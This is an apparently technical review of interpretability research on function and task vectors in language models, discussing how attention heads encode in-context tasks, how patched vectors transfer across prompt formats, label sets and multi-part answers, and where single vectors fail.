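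The contributions add up partly because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. They would have to add up if the attention weights never changed. But the attention weights in each head must sum to 1, so blocking most of the prompt redistributes them in a way that depends on what remains. The fit shows that these changes are regular enough for one set of fitted weights to cover many prompts.

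Wang and colleagues also added the rebuilt vectors to zero-shot prompts, where they recovered most of the real vectors' accuracy. In a smaller check with 20 demonstrations, two tasks and two Gemma models, $R^2$ ranged from 0.69 to 0.90, and the rebuilt vectors reached 82–112% of the real vectors' accuracy. The fit was worst for capitals in Gemma 2 9B, but relative accuracy was highest there, so whatever the sum left out in that case was unnecessary for the task.

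The most informative result on what function vectors contain is a control in which Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from the sub-vectors of other prompts in the batch. This should work as well as using the prompt's own sub-vectors if function vectors held only the task, and fail if they held only their own examples. The result was in between, with a cosine similarity of about 0.80–0.85 in many cases and an $R^2$ of about 0.70–0.80. When they scrambled the entries of the sub-vectors and flipped signs at random, the similarity fell to almost zero.

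Most of a function vector is therefore common to prompts for the same task, even without averaging. The 20–30% that other prompts' sub-vectors do not explain is a rough upper limit on what is specific to one prompt, because some of that mismatch comes from details of the other prompts. This is much better evidence than the clusters because it measures how much the vector depends on its particular prompt.

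Part of the prompt-specific share may come from the query, because every sub-vector includes information the heads took from it, and using sub-vectors from another prompt changes the query as well as the demonstrations. The sum also covers only the FV heads, about 20 of the 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B, while the residual stream at the last token receives the output of all 208. Even a fifth of a vector's squared length can be enough to identify every word in a prompt if the words lie in directions of their own.

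Another comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that the part the vectors have in common contains more than the rule. Five of their tasks include ambiguous demonstrations. For example, "let:let" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while "make:made" fits only the first. They averaged function vectors over prompts with only ambiguous demonstrations, and separately over prompts with only unambiguous ones. The cosine similarity between the two averages was typically well above 0.6 and often above 0.8. Either the models infer the intended task from ambiguous examples, or much of the vector reflects something else the prompts share, such as containing only English verbs.

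### Which demonstrations count most

The fitted weights show which demonstrations have the most influence. Wang and colleagues compared the intact model with an isolated version, in which demonstrations could not attend to each other and the query could not attend to them, though the last token could still attend to everything. The table gives the weights in Gemma 2 2B for prompts with five demonstrations. Only the second and fourth demonstrations are unambiguous for past tenses and capitalization, while all five are unambiguous for capitals.

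| Task and setting | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, isolated | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Capitals, intact | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Past tense, isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Past tense, intact | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| Capitalization, isolated | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Capitalization, intact | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.48 | −0.09 |

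Later demonstrations tend to have more weight in the isolated model. The two unambiguous demonstrations, the second and fourth, have the most weight in the intact model, and some ambiguous ones contribute almost nothing. The second also has the largest weight for capitals, where it is no clearer than the others, so part of its influence must come from its position. The fourth is better evidence that clarity matters, because its weight rises from 0.19 for capitals to about 0.5 for the two ambiguous tasks. The weights for individual tasks may be unreliable, because the published list gives the same five numbers for two different tasks in two different settings, which looks like a copying error.

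Attention shifts in the same direction, toward the unambiguous demonstrations. In past-tense prompts where three of the ten demonstrations were unambiguous, those three received 32% of the FV heads' attention to demonstrations in the isolated model, close to the 30% they would get if attention were equal. In the intact model, they received 61%.

To find the source of this preference, Wang and colleagues replaced the attention keys of ambiguous demonstrations with keys from unambiguous demonstrations in other prompts, and the preference disappeared. The replacement keys came from different words, so the heads must respond to some property that unambiguous demonstrations share.

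Demonstrations that exchange information could improve the vector in two ways. They could change where the FV heads attend, which depends on queries and keys, or change what the heads copy, which depends on values. Wang and colleagues took each of these from either the isolated run or the intact run and measured the resulting vector's accuracy $F$ in all four combinations. They credited attention with its average gain:

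$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

The first argument is 1 if the queries and keys come from the intact run, and the second is 1 if the values do. The credit for values has the same form. Across 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, prompt length and arrangement, attention accounted for a gain of at least five percentage points in 146, and values did in 56. On the ordinary tasks, neither accounted for that much in 48 of 90 combinations. Demonstrations therefore change how much weight other demonstrations get more often than they change what those demonstrations contribute.

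### A blend of examples or a sum of votes

The contributions could add up whether each one is a copy of an example, such as "arrive:depart", or only evidence that the task is to produce antonyms. Two theoretical studies reach opposite conclusions about which it is.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that a task vector acts as a single demonstration that blends the original ones. They analyze transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention, trained on regression problems whose prompts contain an empty token in place of the arrow. Let the columns of $X$ and $Y$ be the inputs and outputs of the demonstrations, and let $\beta$ hold one weight for each. At solutions that Dong and colleagues identify, the first layer writes this vector at the arrow:

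$$z = \begin{bmatrix} \alpha_1 X\beta \\ \alpha_2 Y\beta \end{bmatrix}$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are constants. Later layers can then use it as one demonstration with input $X\beta$ and output $Y\beta$. On this account, the vector consists entirely of example contents.

It may nonetheless be impossible to recover the individual examples. Suppose the demonstrations are $(1,0) \to (2,0)$ and $(0,1) \to (0,3)$. With constants and weights of 1, the blend is $(1,1) \to (2,3)$. Swapping the two outputs leaves the blend unchanged, so it doesn't show which output belongs to which input, and the rule can't be recovered from it. A language model could avoid this loss, because the hidden state at an output word can already contain its relation to the input. A blend of such states would then be close to a sum of the evidence each example gives about the rule. Dong and colleagues also traced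 the flow of information in language models and found that the final arrow draws on the outputs of all the demonstrations. Their conjecture predicts this, but so does almost any account in which the model computes the vector from its examples.

The theoretical model of Wang and colleagues keeps the usual softmax form of attention but allows only two possible tasks, each of which assigns 1 or −1 to every input. Its prediction for the query $x_{n+1}$ is

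$$\hat y = \phi\Big(x_{n+1}, \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \, \psi(x_i, y_i)\Big)$$

Here $\psi$ turns each demonstration into a vector, $a_i$ is the attention it receives, and $\phi$ applies the sum to the query. Training penalizes errors, long vectors and abrupt changes in $\phi$. Wang and colleagues argue that, at any optimum that does better than guessing, the vector for an unambiguous demonstration depends only on the task. Two such demonstrations with different words but the same task would contribute the same vector, which would retain none of their contents.

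The two results disagree mainly because the regression result concerns learning a new task, while the two-task result concerns selecting a known one. In regression, each demonstration adds information about the unknown weights, so a vector that dropped the demonstrations' contents would also lose the task. Finding antonyms or capitals is probably closer to selecting a known task. But language models are also trained to predict texts in which earlier words recur, which rewards keeping those words in a way that the two-task model's training does not.

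A single prompt can also average across its own demonstrations. A proof in *From Compression to Expression* (2025) considers one layer of linear attention, where each of $K$ demonstrations enters the query's state with a weight proportional to $1/(K+1)$. If the demonstrations have equal weights and share a common part, that part keeps $K/(K+1)$ of its length, or 91% with ten demonstrations. If their individual parts are independent, the sum of those parts is typically only $\sqrt{K}/(K+1)$ times as long as one of them, or 29%. More demonstrations would therefore make the vector look more like a pure task representation, although a faint trace of every example might remain readable.

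### Tests for the demonstration words themselves

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a probe can recover the demonstration words from the last token's activation when the task stays the same. The closest patching experiment is in Kim's *Task Schema and Binding* (2025). One prompt pairs Tim with basketball, another pairs him with tennis, and both end by asking about Tim. Kim copied the whole residual stream at the last position from the first prompt to the second, after layer 22 of 24 in OPT-1.3B. The patch transferred the first prompt's answer in 62% of cases.

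Kim concludes that the residual stream carries specific pairs. But at such a late layer, the state may hold only the word "basketball", which the model has already retrieved to answer the query. A better test would use prompts that also pair Ann with a sport. Researchers would take a middle-layer state from a prompt that asks about Tim and insert it into a prompt that asks about Ann. If the model then gave Ann's sport from the first prompt, the state must have held a pair that the query about Tim did not need.

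Kim also patched the outputs of late MLPs between prompts that pair names with foods and prompts that pair names with sports. These patches seemed to carry the kind of task without the specific pairs. But the score was the total probability of words in a category, such as 50 foods. A vector that favored only "pizza" could raise this total as much as one that favored every food.

When the labels are arbitrary, some of the examples' content reaches the last token, because the reader heads that Gao and Gao traced copy the labels there. Their patches detect only what affects the answer, so they don't show whether the wording of the sentences also reaches the last token.

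A fairly simple direct test would be to train a probe on last-token states from thousands of antonym prompts to predict whether "depart" was in the demonstrations. All the prompts would have the same task and format, and the query would vary independently of the demonstrations, so the probe could not succeed by recognizing the task, format or query. The test would have to use individual states at each layer and test the summed output of the FV heads separately from the full residual stream. If the probe succeeded, removing the directions it used would show whether the model needs them to produce antonyms.

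## Whether the vector survives a change of prompt format

A function vector extracted from prompts in one format often works in others. Todd and colleagues extracted GPT-J's vectors from prompts with "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output, then tested them with 20 other templates, which used arrows or words such as "input" and "output" instead. Over the six main tasks, average accuracy was 40.0% with the vectors and 6.2% without them on zero-shot prompts, and 76.2% and 32.3% respectively on prompts with shuffled demonstrations.

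Both averages are well below the results for the original template (57.5% and 90.8%), and the results behind them varied much more. The zero-shot standard deviation was 16.7 points, compared with 1.7 for repeated runs on the original template. Some combinations of task and template must have scored considerably below 40%.

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. The table shows how often GPT-J produced the antonym of a word $x$ with and without the antonym vector.

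| Start of the sentence | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The last sentence is the hardest test because its natural completion is a synonym, but the vector still produced an antonym about half the time. The scoring was fairly generous, though. Todd and colleagues counted a success if the antonym appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, and they added the vector again at every token.

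In a similar test, the English-to-French vector made GPT-J complete 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours". Sometimes the model translated the word and then continued the sentence in French, so the vector seems to encode a bias toward French as well as the rule for translating a word.

None of these tests compares the vector with the one the model would have computed in the new format. The 20 templates are also closely related, since each pairs an input with an output and only the surrounding words and punctuation differ.

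### The same relation as a multiple-choice question

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared the vectors themselves across formats that differ much more. They used seven relations, which they call concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translations, past tenses and plurals. Each appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended French or Spanish prompts, and English multiple-choice prompts. A multiple-choice demonstration of antonyms gives the word "unveil" and four lettered options, and the answer is the letter of the option "conceal". They used 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, 1,050 in total. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

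They scored every attention head in two ways. One score was the average indirect effect used to find FV heads, here averaged over all three formats. The other measures whether a head's outputs are similar for prompts that share a concept. For each pair of prompts $p$ and $q$, let $S_{pq}$ be the cosine similarity of the head's outputs, and let $D_{pq}$ be 1 if the prompts share a concept and 0 otherwise. The head's concept score is the rank correlation between the two over all pairs:

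$$\text{concept score} = \rho(S, D)$$

A head scores high if its outputs tend to be more similar for pairs of prompts that share a concept than for other pairs, whatever the prompts' formats. A concept vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs. Opiełka and colleagues built function vectors in the same way, but from the heads with the largest causal effects. To compare formats, they computed a separate vector for each prompt, so that averaging over prompts could not make the vectors look more alike.

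In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors grouped by prompt format. Vectors from the same type of question had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they covered all seven concepts. Vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from an open-ended prompt and the other from a multiple-choice prompt. The concept vectors grouped by concept instead, but they kept some information about format, since those from the same type of question had a mean similarity of 0.55.

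When Opiełka and colleagues changed the multiple-choice prompts so that the model had to write out the chosen word instead of its letter, the function vectors still grouped by format. The use of letters as answers alone does not explain the difference.

The two methods also selected different heads. In every model, the five best heads on one score included none of the five best on the other, and the top 20 had at most four heads in common. Longer lists overlapped more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two sets of 100 heads had 28 in common, while random sets of that size would share about ten of the model's 1,024 heads. The two scores are therefore somewhat related across the model as a whole.

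### How nearly perpendicular vectors can cause the same task

Vectors from different formats can be nearly perpendicular and still share a concept component that a linear method could find, because a large format signal can hide a small concept signal. So it doesn't follow from the low cosine similarity that the vectors have no such component, as Opiełka and colleagues argue on the grounds that a shared concept should show up in that measure.

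Suppose a vector has four entries, which record how strongly it signals antonyms, plurals, the open-ended format and the multiple-choice format. Consider these three vectors:

| Prompt | Vector |
|---|---|
| Antonyms, multiple choice | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Plurals, multiple choice | (0, 1, 0, 3) |
| Antonyms, open-ended | (1, 0, 3, 0) |

Each vector has a squared length of 10. The two multiple-choice vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, although their concepts differ. The two antonym vectors have a similarity of only 0.1, although their antonym signals are identical. Llama 3.1 70B shows the same pattern, so its function vectors could carry the same concept signal in every format.

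A later layer that uses only the first entry would respond the same way to both antonym vectors. A vector can therefore make the model perform a task in many contexts, even if it differs greatly from the vector the model computes there, as long as the later layers respond to the part the two vectors share. The rest of the vector may do little harm if the new prompt also calls for a one-word answer, as most of the 20 templates do. In a less similar prompt, it may push the model toward the wrong kind of output.

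One way to look for a shared part would be to subtract each format's average vector from the task vectors in that format. In the example, the two multiple-choice vectors average (0.5, 0.5, 0, 3), and subtracting this leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) for antonyms. If the open-ended vector for plurals is (0, 1, 3, 0), the same method also leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) for open-ended antonyms, so the similarity between the two antonym vectors rises from 0.1 to 1.

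The concept score has the same weakness as the raw similarity. A head that writes a small concept signal and a large format signal would score low, because most of its similar pairs would share a format. The two sets of heads may therefore overlap little only because the FV heads write a large format signal, even if they also write a concept signal that is the same in every format.

Patching between formats gives some evidence that the model can use what these heads write in more than one format. In Llama 3.1 70B, Opiełka and colleagues took a head's average output from intact prompts in one format and inserted it into corrupted prompts in another. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by these amounts:

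| Source of the activation | Format of the corrupted prompt | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 41 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 23 |
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 22 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 12 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 2 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 1 |

The activations from multiple-choice prompts helped with open-ended ones even though the vectors were nearly perpendicular. The model might be using a part of the vector that the two formats share, or its later layers might have learned to respond the same way to two different signals. The gains on multiple-choice prompts were tiny, probably because the model has to compare the options and give a letter, which an open-ended prompt doesn't prepare it to do. In all six combinations, the five best heads included at least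 one of the original FV heads and none of the concept heads.

### Steering with each kind of vector

Opiełka and colleagues tested what the vectors do when formats differ by giving the models prompts that mixed two tasks. A prompt might contain three antonym pairs and two English words with their French translations, followed by a query. The models tended to translate the query, and the researchers tried to make them give its antonym instead by adding an antonym vector at the last token.

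For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B initially gave 49% probability to the first part of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most, in percentage points, with vectors extracted in each format.

| Format of the extraction prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
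| Multiple choice | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet", so the French function vector produced the right relation in the wrong language. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly produced the bracket before each answer's letter.

Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the likelihood of French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. Part of what the vector carries therefore seems to be a general "foreign language" signal, which the rest of the prompt narrows to a particular language. This effect was substantial only in the two larger models.

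The concept vectors were more consistent across formats, but their effects were usually smaller than those of function vectors from the matching format. They also had almost no effect in zero-shot prompts, where there was no antonym task to strengthen. In another test, the prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish. Concept vectors extracted from English prompts made the models more likely to give the Spanish antonym, which suggests that the vectors strengthen the antonym relation while the prompt determines the language.

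The comparison favors concept vectors in one respect, because Opiełka and colleagues chose the concept heads for their consistency across the same concepts and formats they later used to build the steering vectors. A fairer test of whether that consistency extends further would use a format that played no part in choosing the heads.

In this study, the vectors that can induce a task absent from the prompt vary with the format, while those that vary less can only strengthen a task already in the prompt. Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations but did not test them. The concept heads might detect the relation and the FV heads apply it, or the concept heads might belong to a backup route that the model doesn't normally need. Cross-format patching failed to pick out the concept heads, which fits the second explanation somewhat better, but patching one head at a time could also miss heads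 that matter only as a group.

### Instructions instead of demonstrations

A prompt can also specify a task with an instruction, such as "Map country names to their capitals", and no demonstrations. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* compares function vectors from such instructions with those from demonstrations on about 50 tasks, mainly in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

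The researchers had a larger model write many instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they replaced it with random tokens, a Wikipedia extract or an instruction for another task, each of similar length and probability to the original. They then found the 20 heads whose average outputs did most to restore the right answer, and summed those outputs as for an ordinary function vector.

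In the best models, the instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. They worked much better in models further trained as assistants than in base models. Vectors from the assistant versions also improved some base models, including Llama-3.1-8B, whose own instruction vectors worked poorly at the standard layer.

The instruction and demonstration sets shared seven of their 20 heads in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, so this overlap is about ten times what chance would give, although the researchers emphasize how small it is. The results therefore fit their description of partly overlapping mechanisms better than they fit two separate mechanisms. In the shared heads, the average outputs for instructions and demonstrations were more alike in later layers.

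Adding both vectors worked better than adding one in three of the four main models, as expected if the two held different information. But adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some cases, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention. The researchers leave open how much came from additional information.

They also built vectors from the heads they had found with one prompt format and those heads' average outputs under the other. Accuracy always fell, but usually by less when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from demonstrations than in the reverse case. They infer that some of the instruction heads play a minor role when the model learns from demonstrations, while the demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

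The causal effects of individual heads support this less clearly. The researchers point out that instruction heads have a larger absolute effect on demonstration prompts than demonstration heads have on instruction prompts. But demonstration heads affect their own prompts two to five times as much as instruction heads affect theirs, so the absolute effects are hard to compare. Instruction heads had 16–25% of the demonstration heads' effect on demonstration prompts, while demonstration heads had 28–50% of the instruction heads' effect on instruction prompts. By this relative measure, the demonstration heads transfer better in all four models.

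The researchers acknowledge that their method may have missed a common representation. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports a candidate, a set of components that are active across different prompting styles for the same task and whose outputs, translated into the model's vocabulary, give words that describe the task. These components are distinct from the FV heads. Differences in how active these components are explain part of the variation in accuracy between prompting styles. Like concept vectors, they are common to several formats, but they appear to have a larger role in producing answers because they influence the mechanisms that retrieve those answers.

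### New labels for the same answers

A prompt's labels can change while its layout and underlying question stay the same. In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) hypothesized that models handle such prompts with an inference step, which works out the answer, followed by a verbalization step, which expresses it in the demonstrations' labels. If so, the inference step should not depend on whether the labels are "true" and "false" or "cat" and "dog".

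One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They tested the hypothesis by patching between two prompts:

1. The source prompt uses the labels "true" and "false", and the model answers "true" to its query.
2. The destination prompt uses "cat" for "true" and "dog" for "false". It has a different query, to which the model answers "dog".
3. They copy the residual stream at the last token from the source to the destination after one layer, and let the remaining layers finish.

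If the model still answers "dog", the copied state had no effect. If it answers "true", the state already contained the source's label. If it answers "cat", the model combined the source's answer with the destination's label.

All three outcomes occurred in Gemma-7B, at different depths. With patching at layers 1 to 17, the model mostly still answered "dog". At layers 18 to 20, it switched to the equivalent of "cat" in at least 70% of cases for nearly all sets of labels. After layer 20, it increasingly answered with the source's own label. Tao and colleagues found a similar sequence in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, and on both film reviews and pairs of sentences.

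The result was less clear for news articles with four categories. When the source's label was "sci/tech", the models sometimes answered "science" or "technology", which matched neither prompt's label exactly. In those cases, the meaning of the answer seems to have transferred without its wording.

The copied state might instead contain only a description of the source's query, which the later layers then classify. To check this, Tao and colleagues used source prompts that demonstrated a different rule with the same labels, for example one based on the kind of text a sentence came from. The destination prompt still demonstrated whether one sentence follows from another, so the later layers couldn't have gotten the source's rule from the destination's examples. In all but one setting, the model gave the answer required by the source's rule clearly more often than chance at some of the relevant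 layers. Tao and colleagues treat this as weaker evidence because changing the rule may have altered other things in the state and the best layers varied between rules.

Their results concern classification tasks on which the models were at least 70% accurate, and they concern the answer to one particular query, not a task vector that works for any query. A model could use different task vectors for the two sets of labels and still arrive at the same internal answer. The experiment shows that the middle-layer state that carries the answer is largely interchangeable between label sets, and that the later layers can express it in labels that the source prompt never contained. The circuit that Gao and Gao traced would produce this result, because it copies the label to the last token only in the upper layers, after the query's class has reached that token. The words "cat" and "dog" would then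 remain at their own positions in the prompt until the upper layers copied one of them.

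## Tasks and positions for which one vector is not enough

Most experiments so far take a vector from one position, the last token before the answer, and use tasks with one-word answers. A single vector does much worse when answers have several parts, and vectors from other positions often have no effect. Some researchers conclude that the model spreads a task over many positions instead of storing it in one vector.

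### Overwriting one position or many

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, draw the strongest conclusion of this kind. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and used eight tasks. In five of them, the model puts a word in capitals, repeats it, or gives its first letter, length or antonym. In the other three, it labels a word's sentiment, doubles a number or continues a pattern such as "A B A B A". With five demonstrations, the model scored 96–100% on every task.

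To test a position, they averaged its residual stream over ten prompts for a source task and overwrote the same position in a prompt for a different task. The intervention succeeded if the model then performed the source task on the destination prompt's query. Overwriting either the last demonstration token or the first query token failed at every layer. Yet a simple classifier could identify the task from the last demonstration token with 100% accuracy from layer 4 onward.

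They then overwrote many positions at once. The table shows how often doing this at layer 8 made the model write a word in capitals when the prompt called for repeating it.

| Positions overwritten | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| All demonstration tokens | 96% |
| Outputs of all demonstrations | 94% |
| Inputs of all demonstrations | 0% |
| Last demonstration only | 0% |

The pair in the table gave one of the best results, as only 7 of the 56 ordered task pairs reached 50%. Cheng and Zhang give an average of 16.7%, although the pair-by-pair results they list average about 12%. In three other small models, the same pair reached 40–90%.

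Overwriting single positions failed for Cheng and Zhang, but this doesn't contradict the 2023 experiments, because they never overwrote the last token of the prompt on its own. They also left the destination prompt's five demonstrations in place, so later layers could still get the original task from the other tokens. They suggest that earlier methods worked because averaging over prompts captures information from many positions. But Hendel and colleagues' method worked with vectors that each came from a single prompt.

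Cheng and Zhang also added noise to one position at a time. In the first half of the model, noise at the first token of the query lowered accuracy by 53–100%, while noise at the last demonstration token had no effect. They conclude that the query position is necessary for the task. But this noise also damages the word the model has to transform, so the drop doesn't show that the position holds the task.

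The demonstrations contained about 19 output tokens. Overwriting up to seven of them switched at most 1% of answers, overwriting ten switched 10%, and overwriting all of them switched 90%. Cheng and Zhang infer that every output position holds necessary information. The results fit the opposite view, that the task information is highly redundant, at least as well. The few outputs left untouched may be enough for the model to continue with the original task.

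### Whether the positions hold output templates

Cheng and Zhang argue that the output tokens hold templates for the format of the answer instead of an abstract task. No answers switched between capitalizing a word with and without a full stop after it, or between giving a word's length as "5" and as "five". But 90% switched between repeating a word with and without a comma.

They attribute these differences to the number of tokens in the output. The state for repeating a word twice could replace the state for another two-word repetition, but not the state for a repetition of three or four words. However, another of their tests contradicts this explanation, because token counts matched in pairs where at most 10% of answers switched and differed slightly in one of the most successful pairs.

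States from the capitals task switched 100% of answers in doubling prompts, while states from the doubling task switched none in capitals prompts. Cheng and Zhang suggest that the capitals task has a more general template, but the scoring may also explain part of the pattern. The query always came from the destination prompt. A doubling prompt ends in a number such as 5, which looks the same in capitals, so a model that merely copied its query would be scored as having switched tasks. A switch in the other direction could never succeed, because a capitals prompt ends in a word such as "cat", which has no double.

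They also found that 95–100% of answers switched between the labels "positive" and "negative" and the labels "good" and "bad". They take this as evidence of an abstract template independent of the label words. Attention heads that copy labels from the demonstrations, like those Gao and Gao traced, would produce the same result. The experiments show that format matters, as it does for function vectors, but not that the model stores a format in place of a rule.

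The results by layer are more informative. Overwriting all demonstration tokens switched 96% of answers at layer 8, 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16. By the middle of the model, the later positions have apparently received most of the information they use from the demonstrations. Vectors from the last token also usually work best at this depth.

### A usable vector just before the answer

Li and colleagues repeated the overwriting procedure in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models and compared positions more systematically. Their prompts put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output, on separate lines, so five format tokens are the same for every task: "Q", its colon, the line break, "A" and its colon. They took the state at each of these tokens from a prompt with demonstrations and inserted it at the same token in a prompt without any, using the best layer for each token.

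On most of 14 simple tasks, only the representation at the colon immediately before the answer restored the task. Those at other tokens had almost no effect, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. There were exceptions, such as naming the company that makes a product, but Li and colleagues think most arose because the answer began with the same token as the input. They call the usable representation "just-in-time" because it appears right before the model uses it, disappears during the next example and forms again.

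A linear classifier, by contrast, could identify the task almost perfectly from any of the format tokens once the prompt contained one complete example. Distinctive vocabularies would make some tasks easy to identify, but accuracy also stayed high on nine tasks that use the same vocabulary, including choosing the first word of a list and reversing the list. The classifier may have relied partly on the lengths of the lists and answers, which still differ among these nine tasks.

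This explains much of the contrast Cheng and Zhang found. Their classifier succeeded because tokens throughout the prompt carry information that identifies the task, but their single-position interventions failed at tokens where a usable vector rarely forms.

The two kinds of representation are not entirely separate. In Gemma 3 27B, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the other format tokens and tested it on the final colon. It identified most tasks with perfect accuracy, and operations on lists 75–81% of the time. The steady signal is therefore still present when the usable vector forms. Inserting states from the colon after "Q" at the final colon also partly restored some tasks.

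In Qwen3 models, vectors from the final colon sometimes also worked at other tokens. A token's own state can therefore fail either because it lacks the necessary information or because later layers don't use that information from that position. Li and colleagues got similar results with function vectors in Qwen3, but they could not get function vectors to induce any task in Gemma 3.

Vectors at the final colon recovered less than half of ordinary accuracy on the two counting tasks. In Qwen3 models, they also recovered less than half on translation into French and on choosing the first of five words. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results, which may depend on several layers or tokens.

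### Answers with several parts

A task can also have different parts that the model performs in turn. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the model must give an antonym, a capital and a French translation, so "upper, Greece, artists" becomes "lower, Athens, artistes". The vector from the colon was usually enough for only the first part. It was sometimes enough for a whole answer when the task repeated one operation or rearranged a list, so answer length is not the only obstacle.

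Li and colleagues then intervened at the commas between the parts. They inserted the state from the matching comma in a prompt with demonstrations and compared it with the state from the colon.

| Model | Colon state: next part correct | Comma state: next part correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% |
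| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% |

The comma state had almost no effect on later parts, which were correct less than 2% of the time. The model therefore seems to form each instruction shortly before carrying it out. Because accuracy was still lower than for the same tasks alone, Li and colleagues think a complete instruction may require information from both the colon and the comma.

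Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) ran the largest test of varied tasks in *One Task Vector is not Enough*. They collected 3,096 tasks from a set of instructions for language models, such as "Re-write the given sentence in the imperative form", and had other models generate at least 30 examples of each. They applied the overwriting procedure to Llama-3-8B, with seven demonstrations of each task. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 10 for format and correctness.

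In a sample of 1,000 tasks, the vectors worked best at layer 15, but their average correctness score was below 3 out of 10 at every layer. Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores, so the vectors often conveyed what kind of answer to give but not how to find it.

Single vectors did work on some fairly complex tasks. One made the model translate a full sentence into French, and another made it turn "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water." But when the task was to label the type of each item in "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model repeated the items in different orders. It also repeated a sentence instead of labelling each word's part of speech. It could do both labelling tasks when given demonstrations. These are only selected examples from one model, judged by another model, but both failures involve applying an operation to several items in turn.

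Tikhonov and colleagues examined this problem by having a model extract the color, city and model name from descriptions of cars and write them in JSON, a standard format for labelled data. For each output token, they replaced the layer-15 state with the state at the matching token in the last demonstration. They compared these subtask vectors with a single vector at the arrow before the output, using 100 descriptions. The table gives the average probability of the correct token.

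| Token to produce | No vector | Single vector | Subtask vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| The car's color | 2% | 2% | 61% |
| The word "city" | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| The car's city | 54% | 55% | 93% |
| The word "model" | 4% | 4% | 42% |
| The car's model | 39% | 39% | 83% |

The single vector barely raised the probabilities, while the subtask vectors greatly raised all of them. In one example, the demonstration described a green car and the new description a red one. The state before "green" made the model write "red", so it acted as an instruction to give the color instead of copying over the old answer. The word "green" may still have been recoverable from that state.

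### Mappings that run in both directions

Dong and colleagues, who conjecture that a task vector acts as one blended demonstration, argue that there are mappings no such vector can express. Let the blended input be $\tilde x$ and the blended output $\tilde y$. In their simplified transformer, the prediction for a query $x$ is, up to a constant,

$$f(x) = Wx, \qquad W = \tilde y\,\tilde x^\top$$

Because $\tilde x^\top x$ is a single number, every prediction is a multiple of $\tilde y$, so the matrix $W$ has rank one. This rank describes the mapping from queries to answers, not the number of dimensions of activation space that the vectors for many tasks occupy.

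Now suppose the task is to change the case of a letter, so "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". If $x$ and $y$ represent the two letters, $W$ has to satisfy

$$Wx = y \quad \text{and} \quad Wy = x$$

Both $x$ and $y$ must be multiples of $\tilde y$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice gives $x = c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. The mapping is therefore possible only if the two letters have the same vector or exactly opposite ones.

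For example, let "a" be $(1,0)$ and "A" be $(0,1)$. Blending the demonstrations a → A and A → a with equal weights gives the input $(1,1)$ and the output $(1,1)$. For the query "a", the prediction is $(1,1)$, which supports "a" and "A" equally, because the blend preserves which letter it is but not whether to capitalize or lowercase it.

Dong and colleagues tested two-way tasks in LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations. Each task mixed a mapping with its reverse, and the input showed which to apply.

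| Mapping | Vector, forward only | Vector, reverse only | Vector, both mixed | Demonstrations, both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
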